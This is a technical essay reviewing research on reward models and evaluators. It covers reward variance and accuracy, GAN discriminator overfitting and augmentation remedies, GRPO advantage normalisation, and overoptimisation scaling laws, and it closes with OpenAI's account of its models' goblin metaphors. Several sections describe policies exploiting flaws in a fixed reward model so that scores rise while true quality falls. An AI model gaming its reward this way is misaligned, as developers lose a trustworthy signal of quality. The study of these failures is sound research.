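*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger argument. It defines reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the gaps between them, so a reward model can have high accuracy and low reward variance, or the reverse.

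The gaps between scores affect how strongly training changes a policy. If a policy has two equally likely answers whose scores differ by g, the reward variance is g²/4, and the slope of the average score with respect to the log-odds of the higher-scoring answer is g/4. Training raises those log-odds in proportion to this slope, so a gap ten times smaller makes the push ten times weaker, and equal scores produce no push.

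Razin and colleagues extend this to language models in general. Their first theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a chosen amount, which is proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the first steps of training small. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small, so the steps can't grow quickly. The limit applies to gains in true quality as well as gains in score, however accurate the reward model is. But it is only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

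The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model from which the policy learns as slowly as you like, and an almost completely inaccurate one from which it learns much faster. The accurate model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one scores a single excellent answer far above the rest and ranks the others backwards. With 100 possible answers, it orders only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2 per cent. The policy still learns to give the excellent answer, although this takes longer if that answer starts out rare.

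These are extreme cases, and the second theorem covers only simplified policies with a separate adjustable weight for each answer. The theorem doesn't imply that policies usually learn slowly from accurate reward models. Accuracy also matters more in some uses than in others. Best-of-N sampling keeps only the top-scoring draft, so only the drafts' order matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

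*MMR1* (2025), a study of models that reason about images and text, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. Its theorem states that, with a basic training algorithm called REINFORCE, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the variance of the scores. But this improvement is in the reward model's own score, and quality may not improve with it.

### Training with an accurate but flat reward

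To test their theorems, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could measure, so they used ArmoRM's scores. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the proportion of pairs that came from the policy itself rather than the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a flattened version of ArmoRM, which kept its ranking but gave the answers scores that were closer together. The table shows three of the five trained reward models, with all scores on the same scale.

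| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

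The flattened version ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could even raise ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the flattened one, which the researchers built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. They say the relationship between accuracy and improvement can differ in other sets of reward models.

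The advantage of high variance also didn't last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models, and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. Because it was inaccurate, these gains didn't produce a higher true reward.

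### Which differences help a policy learn?

In reply, Viswanathan and colleagues distinguish score differences between answers of different quality, which are helpful, from those between equally good answers, which are harmful. Reward variance adds the two together.

The marking example shows how noise can come to account for more of the variance in scores during training. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are worth three marks and half are worth four, and the evaluator makes the same errors as before. Real differences in quality contribute 0.25 to the variance and the errors contribute about 0.083, so a quarter of the variance is noise. Later in training, 95 per cent of the solutions are worth four marks. Real differences now contribute only 0.0475 and the errors still contribute 0.083, so noise makes up 64 per cent of the variance. As the policy improves, a larger share of what it can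 still learn from the scores is spurious.

This could explain why high-variance reward models helped early on and disappointed later, but the experiments with Pythia can't confirm it, because any mismatch between the score and the true reward could cause the same decline. More importantly, the experiments used ArmoRM as the true reward, and it had the lowest specificity of the four models on the Ties questions. If ArmoRM scores Strýcová slightly above Hsieh, naming Strýcová counts as a real improvement. Almost no two answers are equally good by this standard, so the experiments couldn't measure the effect of giving different scores to equally good answers.

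The harm from small false differences also depends on the training algorithm. Under the penalised objective with a τ of 0.1, a gap of 0.01 makes one answer only 1.1 times as likely as the other. But many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each and divides by the standard deviation. Four equally good answers that score 5.00, 5.01, 5.00 and 5.01 end up with −1, 1, −1 and 1, the same as if they had scored 0, 10, 0 and 10. GRPO can therefore turn a trivial preference into a strong training signal when the answers in a group are about equally good.

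One result seems to contradict the idea that separating equal answers is harmful. In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the rewards for mathematics problems, which are mostly simple values such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The noise gave different rewards to equally correct answers, yet training with GRPO improved. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 48.0 to 52.6 per cent, and 1,000 training steps with noise did better than 9,000 without it. Ten times as much noise made results worse.

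However, this noise was new each time and did not depend on the answer's content. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that, under REINFORCE, independent noise that averages zero leaves the direction of training correct on average and only makes individual steps more erratic. A reward model's preference for Strýcová over Hsieh is the same every time, so a policy can learn it. The added noise may have helped because GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers with identical rewards. In line with this, Wei and colleagues found that adding noise to a reward model's continuous scores did not change learning speed or final accuracy.

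The other half of the reply, that separating answers of different quality helps, also has exceptions. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the group behind the reward-variance theorems, shows that an accurate score for a mediocre answer can hold a policy back. In the simplest version of the analysis, the push on each answer equals its probability times the difference between its score and the current average.

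Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, a half-right answer 49 per cent of the time and a fully right answer 1 per cent of the time. If these answers score 0, 0.5 and 1, the average score is 0.255. The training push towards each answer is its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average. That is 0.49 × 0.245, or 0.12, for the half-right answer and 0.01 × 0.745, or about 0.007, for the fully right answer. The push towards the half-right answer is 16 times as strong, and the policy can keep favouring that answer for a very long time. If the half-right answer scored 0 instead, only the fully right answer would have a positive push.

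In this case, an evaluator that gives wrong and half-right answers the same score trains the policy better than one that correctly scores half-right answers higher. Shang and colleagues found the same problem in experiments with partial credit, when the policy started out much more likely to give partly correct answers than fully correct ones. They also developed versions of ranking accuracy that account for how harmful each error is. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

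Researchers could test this directly by training copies of a policy on two reward models that have the same discriminative ability and total variance but different specificity. They would need a true measure of quality that allows for ties, such as a program that checks answers. They would also need to measure specificity on answers the policy actually writes, because Shang and colleagues show that wrong scores for very unlikely answers have almost no effect. Training a third copy with random noise in place of fixed preferences would show whether the harm depends on the policy being able to learn the false differences.

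Critics of oversensitive reward models would be right if the policy drifted towards outputs scored higher for arbitrary reasons and its true quality suffered. Oversensitivity would matter much less than they think if a less specific reward model trained an equally good policy. Viswanathan and colleagues got better policies in many runs by grouping similar scores together, but grouping changes the total variance and the ranking as well as the specificity, so we can't tell from those runs which change improved the policies.

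## What happened when image generators were trained against an overfitted judge?

Experiments with image generators are an older and cleaner test of how an overfitted evaluator affects the system it scores. In 2020 and 2021, researchers trained generators on too few photographs, so the discriminator, which evaluates the generator's images, overfitted. They then reduced the overfitting without adding photographs.

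In a generative adversarial network, the generator turns random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator gives the picture a score, which is positive if it classifies the picture as a real photograph and negative if it classifies it as generated. After each adjustment to the discriminator, the training program calculates how changing each pixel of a generated picture would change the score. It uses the results, called the discriminator's gradient, to adjust the generator so that its next pictures score higher. The generator learns only from this gradient and never receives a photograph, so it cannot correct any mistakes in how the discriminator identifies photographs.

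### How too few photographs spoil the pictures

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained StyleGAN2, then a leading image generator, on subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces. Training started the same way with every subset. The pictures improved for a while and then got worse, and the decline began sooner with fewer photographs.

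Early in training, the discriminator's scores for photographs of faces and for generated pictures overlapped. The scores drifted apart as the discriminator became more confident, and the generated pictures began to deteriorate at about the point where little overlap remained. The discriminator also became less accurate on photographs that the researchers had kept out of training, and its scores for these fell towards those of generated pictures. It had memorised its training photographs, so its growing confidence did not mean that it was getting better at recognising real faces.

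This discriminator was oversensitive in the same sense as the reward models that scored Wimbledon champions unevenly. It gave very different scores to training photographs and held-out photographs, although both were equally real. With so few training photographs, it could tell them from generated pictures just as well by memorising them as by learning what faces look like. Noisy labels weren't the cause, because every image was correctly labelled as real or generated.

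Karras and colleagues found that the gradient also became very simple over time, because the discriminator's score came to depend on only a few features. The generator could raise its score by getting those features right, whatever the rest of the picture looked like. In *Deceive D*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained StyleGAN2 on small datasets and got ripple patterns across human and cat faces, anime portraits with misplaced features, and completely distorted birds.

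Both teams measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image-recognition network converts each picture into a set of numerical features, and FID compares the distribution of these features in generated pictures with their distribution in real ones. For a single feature, it would be

FID = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The full version also accounts for how the features vary together. A lower FID is better, and zero is a perfect match. Because of the second term, a generator that produces the same flawless face every time gets a poor FID.

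In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, StyleGAN2's FID worsened from 3.9 with all 70,000 faces to 27.7 with 7,000, 37.8 with 5,000, and 86.4 with 1,000. A generator might do worse with fewer photographs even if its evaluator hadn't overfitted, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the damage came from the discriminator's overfitting. To find out, researchers had to reduce the overfitting while keeping the same photographs.

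### Adaptive discriminator augmentation

Developers often reduce overfitting in an image classifier by training it on altered copies of its pictures, such as rotated or recoloured ones. But in a generative adversarial network, this teaches the generator to produce rotated and recoloured pictures. Karras and colleagues instead applied the alterations to both real and generated pictures before the discriminator received them, whether they were training the discriminator or the generator. They used twelve transformations, including flips, rotations, shifts and changes of colour, and applied each with the same probability, p. At a p of 0.2, only about 7 per cent of pictures are left unaltered.

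It isn't obvious why the generator should then produce normal pictures, since the discriminator rarely receives one. Rotation is the easiest case. Suppose all the photographs are upright, and with probability p the program rotates each picture by an angle chosen at random from 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The table compares a generator that makes upright faces with one that makes sideways faces.

| p | Upright after rotation, if the generator makes upright faces | Upright after rotation, if the generator makes sideways faces |
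|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |

The altered photographs have the same proportions as the middle column. When p is below 1, a generator can match them only by making upright faces. When p is 1, all four orientations are equally common whatever the generator makes, so it settles on one at random. In practice, this can happen at a slightly lower p, because networks trained on limited samples can miss a small difference in proportions. The generator reliably made upright faces up to a p of about 0.85, and the researchers concluded that staying below 0.8 is generally safe.

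An augmentation is safe if it never turns two different distributions of pictures into the same one, because matching the altered distributions then means matching the originals. Individual pictures needn't be recoverable. Even replacing 90 per cent of pictures with black squares is safe in principle, because the remaining 10 per cent still show the original distribution.

An earlier method, balanced consistency regularisation, lacks this safeguard. It trains the discriminator to give a picture the same score before and after an alteration, such as a small shift. In tests by Karras and colleagues, the generator then produced faces in slightly shifted positions, and the average of 10,000 of them was visibly blurred. An evaluator trained to ignore a difference will not draw false distinctions based on it, but the policy is then free to vary in that way even where the difference matters.

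The best strength of augmentation depended on the amount of data. With 2,000 photographs, strong augmentation worked best. With the full collection and its mirror images, 140,000 in all, every kind of augmentation made the pictures worse. The researchers therefore adjusted p during training, and tested two measures of overfitting to guide it:

r_v = (E[D_train] − E[D_validation]) / (E[D_train] − E[D_generated])

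r_t = E[sign(D_train)]

D is the discriminator's score for training photographs, held-out (validation) photographs or generated pictures. E is an average over four consecutive batches (256 images), and sign is 1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one.

r_v is the false gap in average score between training and held-out photographs, which are equally real, as a share of the gap between training photographs and generated pictures. If training photographs average 4, held-out photographs −2 and generated pictures −4, r_v is 6/8, or 0.75. It would be 0 if held-out photographs scored like training photographs, and 1 if they scored like generated pictures.

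The other measure, r_t, needs no held-out photographs, which is useful when photographs are scarce. It is 0 when half of the training photographs get positive scores and 1 when all of them do. It is cruder because a discriminator that hasn't overfitted can also classify every photograph correctly if the generator is bad. Using either measure prevented overfitting in the experiments, and the researchers chose r_t with a target of 0.6, at which 80 per cent of training photographs get positive scores.

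The value of p starts at zero. After every four batches, it rises by about 0.0005 if r_t is above 0.6 and falls by the same amount if r_t is below 0.6, but it can't go below zero. This step size lets p climb from 0 to 1 over 500,000 images.

### What the generators gained

Adaptive augmentation beat the best fixed p the researchers found in their search. A fixed p tended to be too high early in training and too low later. With adaptive augmentation, the gradients stayed detailed and the pictures mostly stopped getting worse over time. With the set of 2,000 photographs, however, quality started to slip once p exceeded about 0.5, and p eventually rose past the safe limit.

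The improvements were large on small datasets. FID fell from 57.3 to 18.2 on 1,336 faces from museum artworks, and from 97.7 to 15.7 on 1,944 microscope images of breast cancer tissue. More surprisingly, it also fell on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 50,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. Adaptive augmentation reduced StyleGAN2's FID on CIFAR-10 from 6.96 to 3.49, and tuning the network for this dataset lowered it to 2.42. The previous record was 5.59. Overfitting had apparently been limiting results on a benchmark that few people considered small.

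Karras and colleagues tried to stop the discriminator from memorising by making it smaller, but found that this generally made the pictures worse and did not prevent overfitting. They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Even with its strength adjusted by the same adaptive rule, dropout helped much less than augmentation.

When the training set is small, a good FID is weak evidence that a generator's output is varied. The researchers calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that only copies its training photographs. With 1,000 photographs, it was the same as that of the real generator trained with adaptive augmentation. At that size, FID can't distinguish a generator that produces new faces from one that reproduces old ones.

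### Presenting generated pictures as real

Jiang and colleagues reduced overfitting with adaptive pseudo augmentation, which labels some of the generator's pictures as real when training the discriminator. The method doesn't alter any pictures. The probability of labeling a generated picture as real is adjusted by the same rule as before, with the same target of 0.6.

If the method replaces a share α of the photographs with generated pictures, the ideal discriminator's probability that a picture x is real becomes

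D*(x) = [(1 − α) p_data(x) + α p_g(x)] / [(1 − α) p_data(x) + (1 + α) p_g(x)]

where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are how often x occurs among real and generated pictures. Without the method, α is 0, and a picture that only the generator makes gets a probability of 0. With an α of 0.5, it gets one third. The discriminator can therefore never be completely confident that a picture is generated. The researchers prove that the best generator still matches the real distribution exactly, as long as α stays below 1. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, however, and doesn't explain why the method helps when photographs are scarce.

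Adding false labels can reduce overfitting in the discriminator, even though wrong labels do a lot of harm to reward models. The mislabelled pictures come fresh from the generator, so the discriminator has little chance to memorise them, whereas a wrong label in a preference dataset stays attached to the same two answers on every training pass.

| Training method | FID, 5,153 cats | FID, 5,000 faces | FID, 70,000 faces |
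|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 alone | 7.7 | 37.8 | 3.86 |
| With adaptive discriminator augmentation | 6.1 | 11.4 | 4.02 |
| With adaptive pseudo augmentation | 4.9 | 13.2 | 3.68 |
| With both | 4.4 | 8.4 | 3.81 |

These results show that much of the damage came from the discriminator. With the same 5,000 photographs of faces, adaptive discriminator augmentation closed 78 per cent of the gap in FID between the small and full datasets, pseudo augmentation closed 72 per cent, and the two together closed 87 per cent. Altering pictures may give the discriminator extra information, such as what a face looks like in different colours. Pseudo augmentation adds none, so extra information cannot explain its improvement.

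The table also shows that making an evaluator's task harder can worsen results when it isn't overfitting much. With all 70,000 faces, altering the pictures made the FID slightly worse.

Using pseudo augmentation mattered more than adjusting its strength during training. With 5,000 faces, it reduced FID from 37.8 to 14.6 at a fixed probability of 0.5 and to 13.2 with the adaptive rule, so the fixed version achieved 94 per cent of the improvement. Milder remedies did little. Training the discriminator to rate photographs as 90 per cent likely to be real, instead of 100 per cent, reduced FID only to 34.0, and adding noise to its inputs raised FID to 41.0.

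### Which remedies have held up?

Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures step by step and don't need a discriminator, now produce better images than StyleGAN2. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) acknowledge this in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, but point out that diffusion models need even more computing power and also depend on large datasets. They retested StyleGAN2 with adaptive discriminator augmentation and with DiffAugment, a similar method that other researchers developed at about the same time, which keeps the strength of the augmentation fixed.

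| Training images | StyleGAN2 alone | With adaptive augmentation | With DiffAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 faces | 207.9 | 37.7 | 53.8 |
| 1,127 faces | 184.0 | 16.7 | 42.8 |
| 19,451 faces | 18.4 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| 120 scenes | 274.1 | 234.0 | 250.9 |
| 1,200 scenes | 90.6 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| 14,735 scenes | 21.1 | 16.1 | 16.2 |

Augmentation improved FID in every case, so the main finding from 2020 held up in an independent test. The adaptive version had a large advantage with 1,127 faces but little or none with the largest datasets. Since the two methods also use different transformations, we can't attribute the whole difference to adaptive control.

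With 119 faces, adaptive augmentation reduced FID by 82 per cent, but De Mitri and colleagues still saw mode collapse, in which a generator produces nearly the same output whatever its random input. With 120 scenes, all the methods produced little more than coloured patches. Adding DiffAugment to BigGAN, another generator, worsened its FID on the 119 faces from 279 to 391. Augmentation seems to work well with thousands of images but unreliably with about a hundred.

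The benchmark didn't include pseudo augmentation, so the results for pseudo augmentation lack the same independent check. *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (Abdollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2023, since updated with work from 2025) describes several later methods that also adjust to the discriminator's overfitting. NICE and DANI add noise to the discriminator's features or inputs and increase it as overfitting grows. Others build the discriminator on a vision model already trained on a large dataset. DynamicD revives the idea of a smaller discriminator by using a random part of the network at each step.

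Abdollahzadeh and colleagues warn that altering pictures fails when it changes their meaning. Karras and colleagues had argued that their alterations were safe for any dataset because the generator doesn't copy them. Both claims can be true, because an alteration the generator never copies could still hide details that the discriminator needs.

### How far the results apply to reward models

A discriminator that classified its training data almost perfectly gave the generator poor guidance. Comparing its scores on training and held-out photographs revealed the problem, which the training scores alone did not. The same basic failure occurs in reward models, and the same comparison works for them. The numerator of r_v is close to the measure of memorisation that Verhoeven and colleagues used for preference pairs.

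The simpler measure, r_t, doesn't work for reward models. A well-trained generator's pictures should be hard to tell from photographs, so a very confident discriminator suggests overfitting. But a reward model is supposed to separate good answers from bad ones, so its confidence may be justified. Its scores also have no natural zero, so the signs that r_t relies on would be meaningless.

Reward models probably overfit less severely than these discriminators did. The 500,000 images over which p can climb from 0 to 1 amount to 250 passes through a set of 2,000 photographs, whereas developers commonly train a reward model for one pass. Reward models also usually start from a trained language model. Starting from a trained network helped image generators considerably but didn't solve the problem. When Karras and colleagues started with networks trained on a large set of faces, quality on small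 datasets was reasonable at first but soon got worse as training continued.

The generator also gets more detailed feedback than a language model does in training. It receives a direction in which to change each pixel, while a language model typically receives one number for a whole answer. A reward model can still rely on a few features, such as length, but the language model has to discover them by trying different answers.

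The largest difference is that a discriminator keeps training while most reward models stay fixed. The discriminator therefore has more opportunity to memorise the photographs it trains on, but it can also correct some of its mistakes. If a flaw in the generator's pictures raises their score, those pictures become training examples of generated images, and the discriminator can learn to score them lower. Developers can also update language-model evaluators during training, but if the reward model is fixed, outputs that exploit a flaw in it can keep scoring highly until training ends.

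## What happens to a language model trained against an overfitted evaluator?

A language model trained against a fixed reward model can learn the reward model's mistakes but can't correct them. Depending on the mistake, the model may waste training, give worse answers, develop an odd habit or produce a narrower range of answers. Researchers have measured all of these effects, but few of their experiments separate overfitting from an evaluator's other faults.

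### Training on trivial differences

The waste is easiest to calculate for GRPO, which rescales the scores within each group of answers into advantages:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. The table shows three groups of four answers.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages | Advantages without the division |
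|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.007 | 0, +1.41, 0, −1.41 | 0, +0.01, 0, −0.01 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.004 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025, +0.0075 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |

In the last group, two answers are right and two are wrong. The answers in the other groups are practically equal, yet some of them get larger advantages than a right answer does. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per group, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 therefore have the same effect as scores of 0 and 1.

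Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages in a group add up to the number of answers, however close the scores are. Suppose that in a batch of 100 prompts, the policy's answers to 60 are equally good and score like the first group in the table, while its answers to the other 40 score like the last. The 60 prompts then contribute 60 per cent of the batch's total squared advantage, when they would contribute 0.03 per cent without the division. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum squared error in each prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the scores. Other things being equal, it is a hundred times higher when the variance is a hundredth as large.

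A checker that gives only 1 or 0 mostly avoids this problem. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that if k of G answers are right, the size of the GRPO update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. For eight answers, this expression equals 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when one is right, and zero when all or none are. They calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems, 44 per cent of groups of eight answers would produce no update.

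A reward model would almost never give eight answers exactly the same score, so with GRPO nearly every group of eight would produce a full-sized update. Some of those updates would be useful, because one wrong solution can be closer to correct than another. But when every answer is right, there may be little left to learn except the reward model's arbitrary preferences.

Giving a faulty reward less weight may not help. Suppose the total reward is a main reward plus λ times a bonus, and every answer in a group earns the same main reward. The differences between the totals and their standard deviation are both proportional to λ, so λ cancels when one is divided by the other to calculate the advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents that received an extra reward for prediction. Training still collapsed after the weight of that reward had been gradually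 reduced to about 0.07.

Several variants of GRPO leave out the division. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed it to create Dr. GRPO, because dividing gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a released family of language models, gives the same reason for omitting it. RLOO, an alternative, compares each answer with the average of the others and doesn't divide. Bay and Yearick show that this is the same as Dr. GRPO's calculation up to a constant. DAPO, a popular variant, keeps the division but discards groups in which every score is identical. That saves time with a pass-or-fail checker, but a reward model seldom produces such groups.

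The best test of the division with a reward model comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with a public reward model scoring eight answers to each. Dropping the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent. Its win rate on creative writing prompts rose from 61 to 68 per cent, although the error ranges overlapped slightly. GPT-4o judged the answers on both benchmarks, so these gains depend on another learned evaluator.

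Li and colleagues found that the division made little difference in mathematics, where a program marked each answer right or wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a similar result for a one-billion-parameter model after 80 training steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Standard GRPO reached 52.6 per cent accuracy. Two runs without the division or a similar adjustment for answer length reached 52.9 and 54.4 per cent, an average gain smaller than the difference between the two runs.

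The division also has benefits. According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), developers have repeatedly found that it stabilises training and lets a policy learn from fewer samples. In *GDPO* (2026), researchers trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. With the division, 76 per cent of the model's outputs had the right format, but without it none did, and average accuracy fell from 30.2 to 29.3 per cent. This is probably because a reward with small differences can have little effect beside one with large differences unless the division amplifies it. Amplification is useful when the small differences are real, as they are in formatting, but harmful when they are noise.

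A related problem can arise when a model is trained to forecast partly random events, even if the scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards overstates the advantage of extreme forecasts and makes the model overconfident. Without the division, the advantages were approximately unbiased and the trained model's forecasts were well calibrated.

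### When true quality starts to fall

Overoptimisation can reverse a model's improvement, whereas wasted training may only delay it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They used those scores to label the better answer in each pair, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on the labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models.

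True quality rose at first and later fell, while the small reward models' scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each way of optimising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in true quality. Then

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate how generating more drafts affects quality. The next table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

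| Drafts per prompt (n) | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, the peak comes at d = α/(2β) = 2, and sending the best of 60,000 drafts is hardly better than sending the best of four. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it held when they tested it at 60,000.

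For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at ln d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is a gain of 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4, and quality returns to its starting level at about 55. If β were 0.4, the peak would be a gain of 1.79 at a KL divergence of 20. A modest improvement in the reward model therefore lets developers train the policy much further before quality starts to fall. In the experiments, larger reward models did better because β changed with their size, while α stayed nearly constant.

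More preference data helped too, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the reward models did little better than chance. Four passes through the same data gave exactly the same true quality as one pass, so repetition did no measurable harm in this test, but one pass through four times as much data did substantially better. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. We would expect this if overfitting contributes to overoptimisation, since overfitting raises held-out loss, but other faults raise it too.

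A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. The quality of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

These curves don't isolate the effect of overfitting. The large reward model always chose the answer it scored higher, so the training labels had no random errors. The small reward models might still have fitted chance patterns in which answers appeared in the data, but they might also have been too small to copy the large model, or have had to score unfamiliar kinds of answers. Gao and colleagues also point out that their method gives only a lower limit on overoptimisation, and probably underestimates it more as the small reward models approach the size of the large one. The experiments also don't cover any mismatch between people's labels and what people want.

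Their calculations also suggest that random noise can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. When training raises the score, the expected share of the rise that reflects true quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, a quarter of the rise in score comes from noise rather than better answers. But quality still increases whenever the score does. For quality to fall while the score rises, the errors must have a different distribution or depend on the answers in some other way, for instance by growing as the policy's answers become less like the reward model's training data.

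The fall in quality is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, compares it with overfitting, in which results on new data also tend to improve before they get worse. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is the score on a finite sample.

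Stopping training early is a standard defence against overfitting. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty on KL divergence had a similar effect. It made quality level off sooner but didn't produce better answers at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### What later work has changed

Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for three methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that overoptimisation tends to decrease when developers retrain the reward model over successive rounds.

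The original study found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each small reward model, they found the number of drafts that gave the highest true quality. This peak rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

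This growth is very slow: if the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the peak by only 41 per cent. The theory also implies that the best KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the same increase in data would only about double it. Training far past that point risks overoptimisation, and stopping well before it gives up some of the possible improvement.

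Aouad and colleagues also tested random labelling errors, which the 2022 experiments had left out. About a third of the labels differed from the error-free ones, and the same rule still fitted well, though slightly less closely. The rule isn't yet certain, however. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent of the variation, against 99.2 per cent for its square root. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and used no human preferences. The researchers also located each peak by measuring true quality, which developers of a real chatbot can't do so easily.

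### OpenAI's goblins

A small preference in a reward can turn into a noticeable habit, as happened with OpenAI's commercial models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase didn't seem alarming at first, but it became much more obvious with GPT-5.4.

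Responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined. The preference was therefore widespread, but this figure doesn't measure how large it was. Even a small preference can change a model's behaviour if it points the same way in thousands of comparisons, especially when an algorithm such as GRPO magnifies small differences. OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used.

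The habit also spread to responses that the reward never scored. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was told to be nerdy. But as creature words became more common in those responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion when the model had no such instructions. The same network writes both kinds of response, so a change that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

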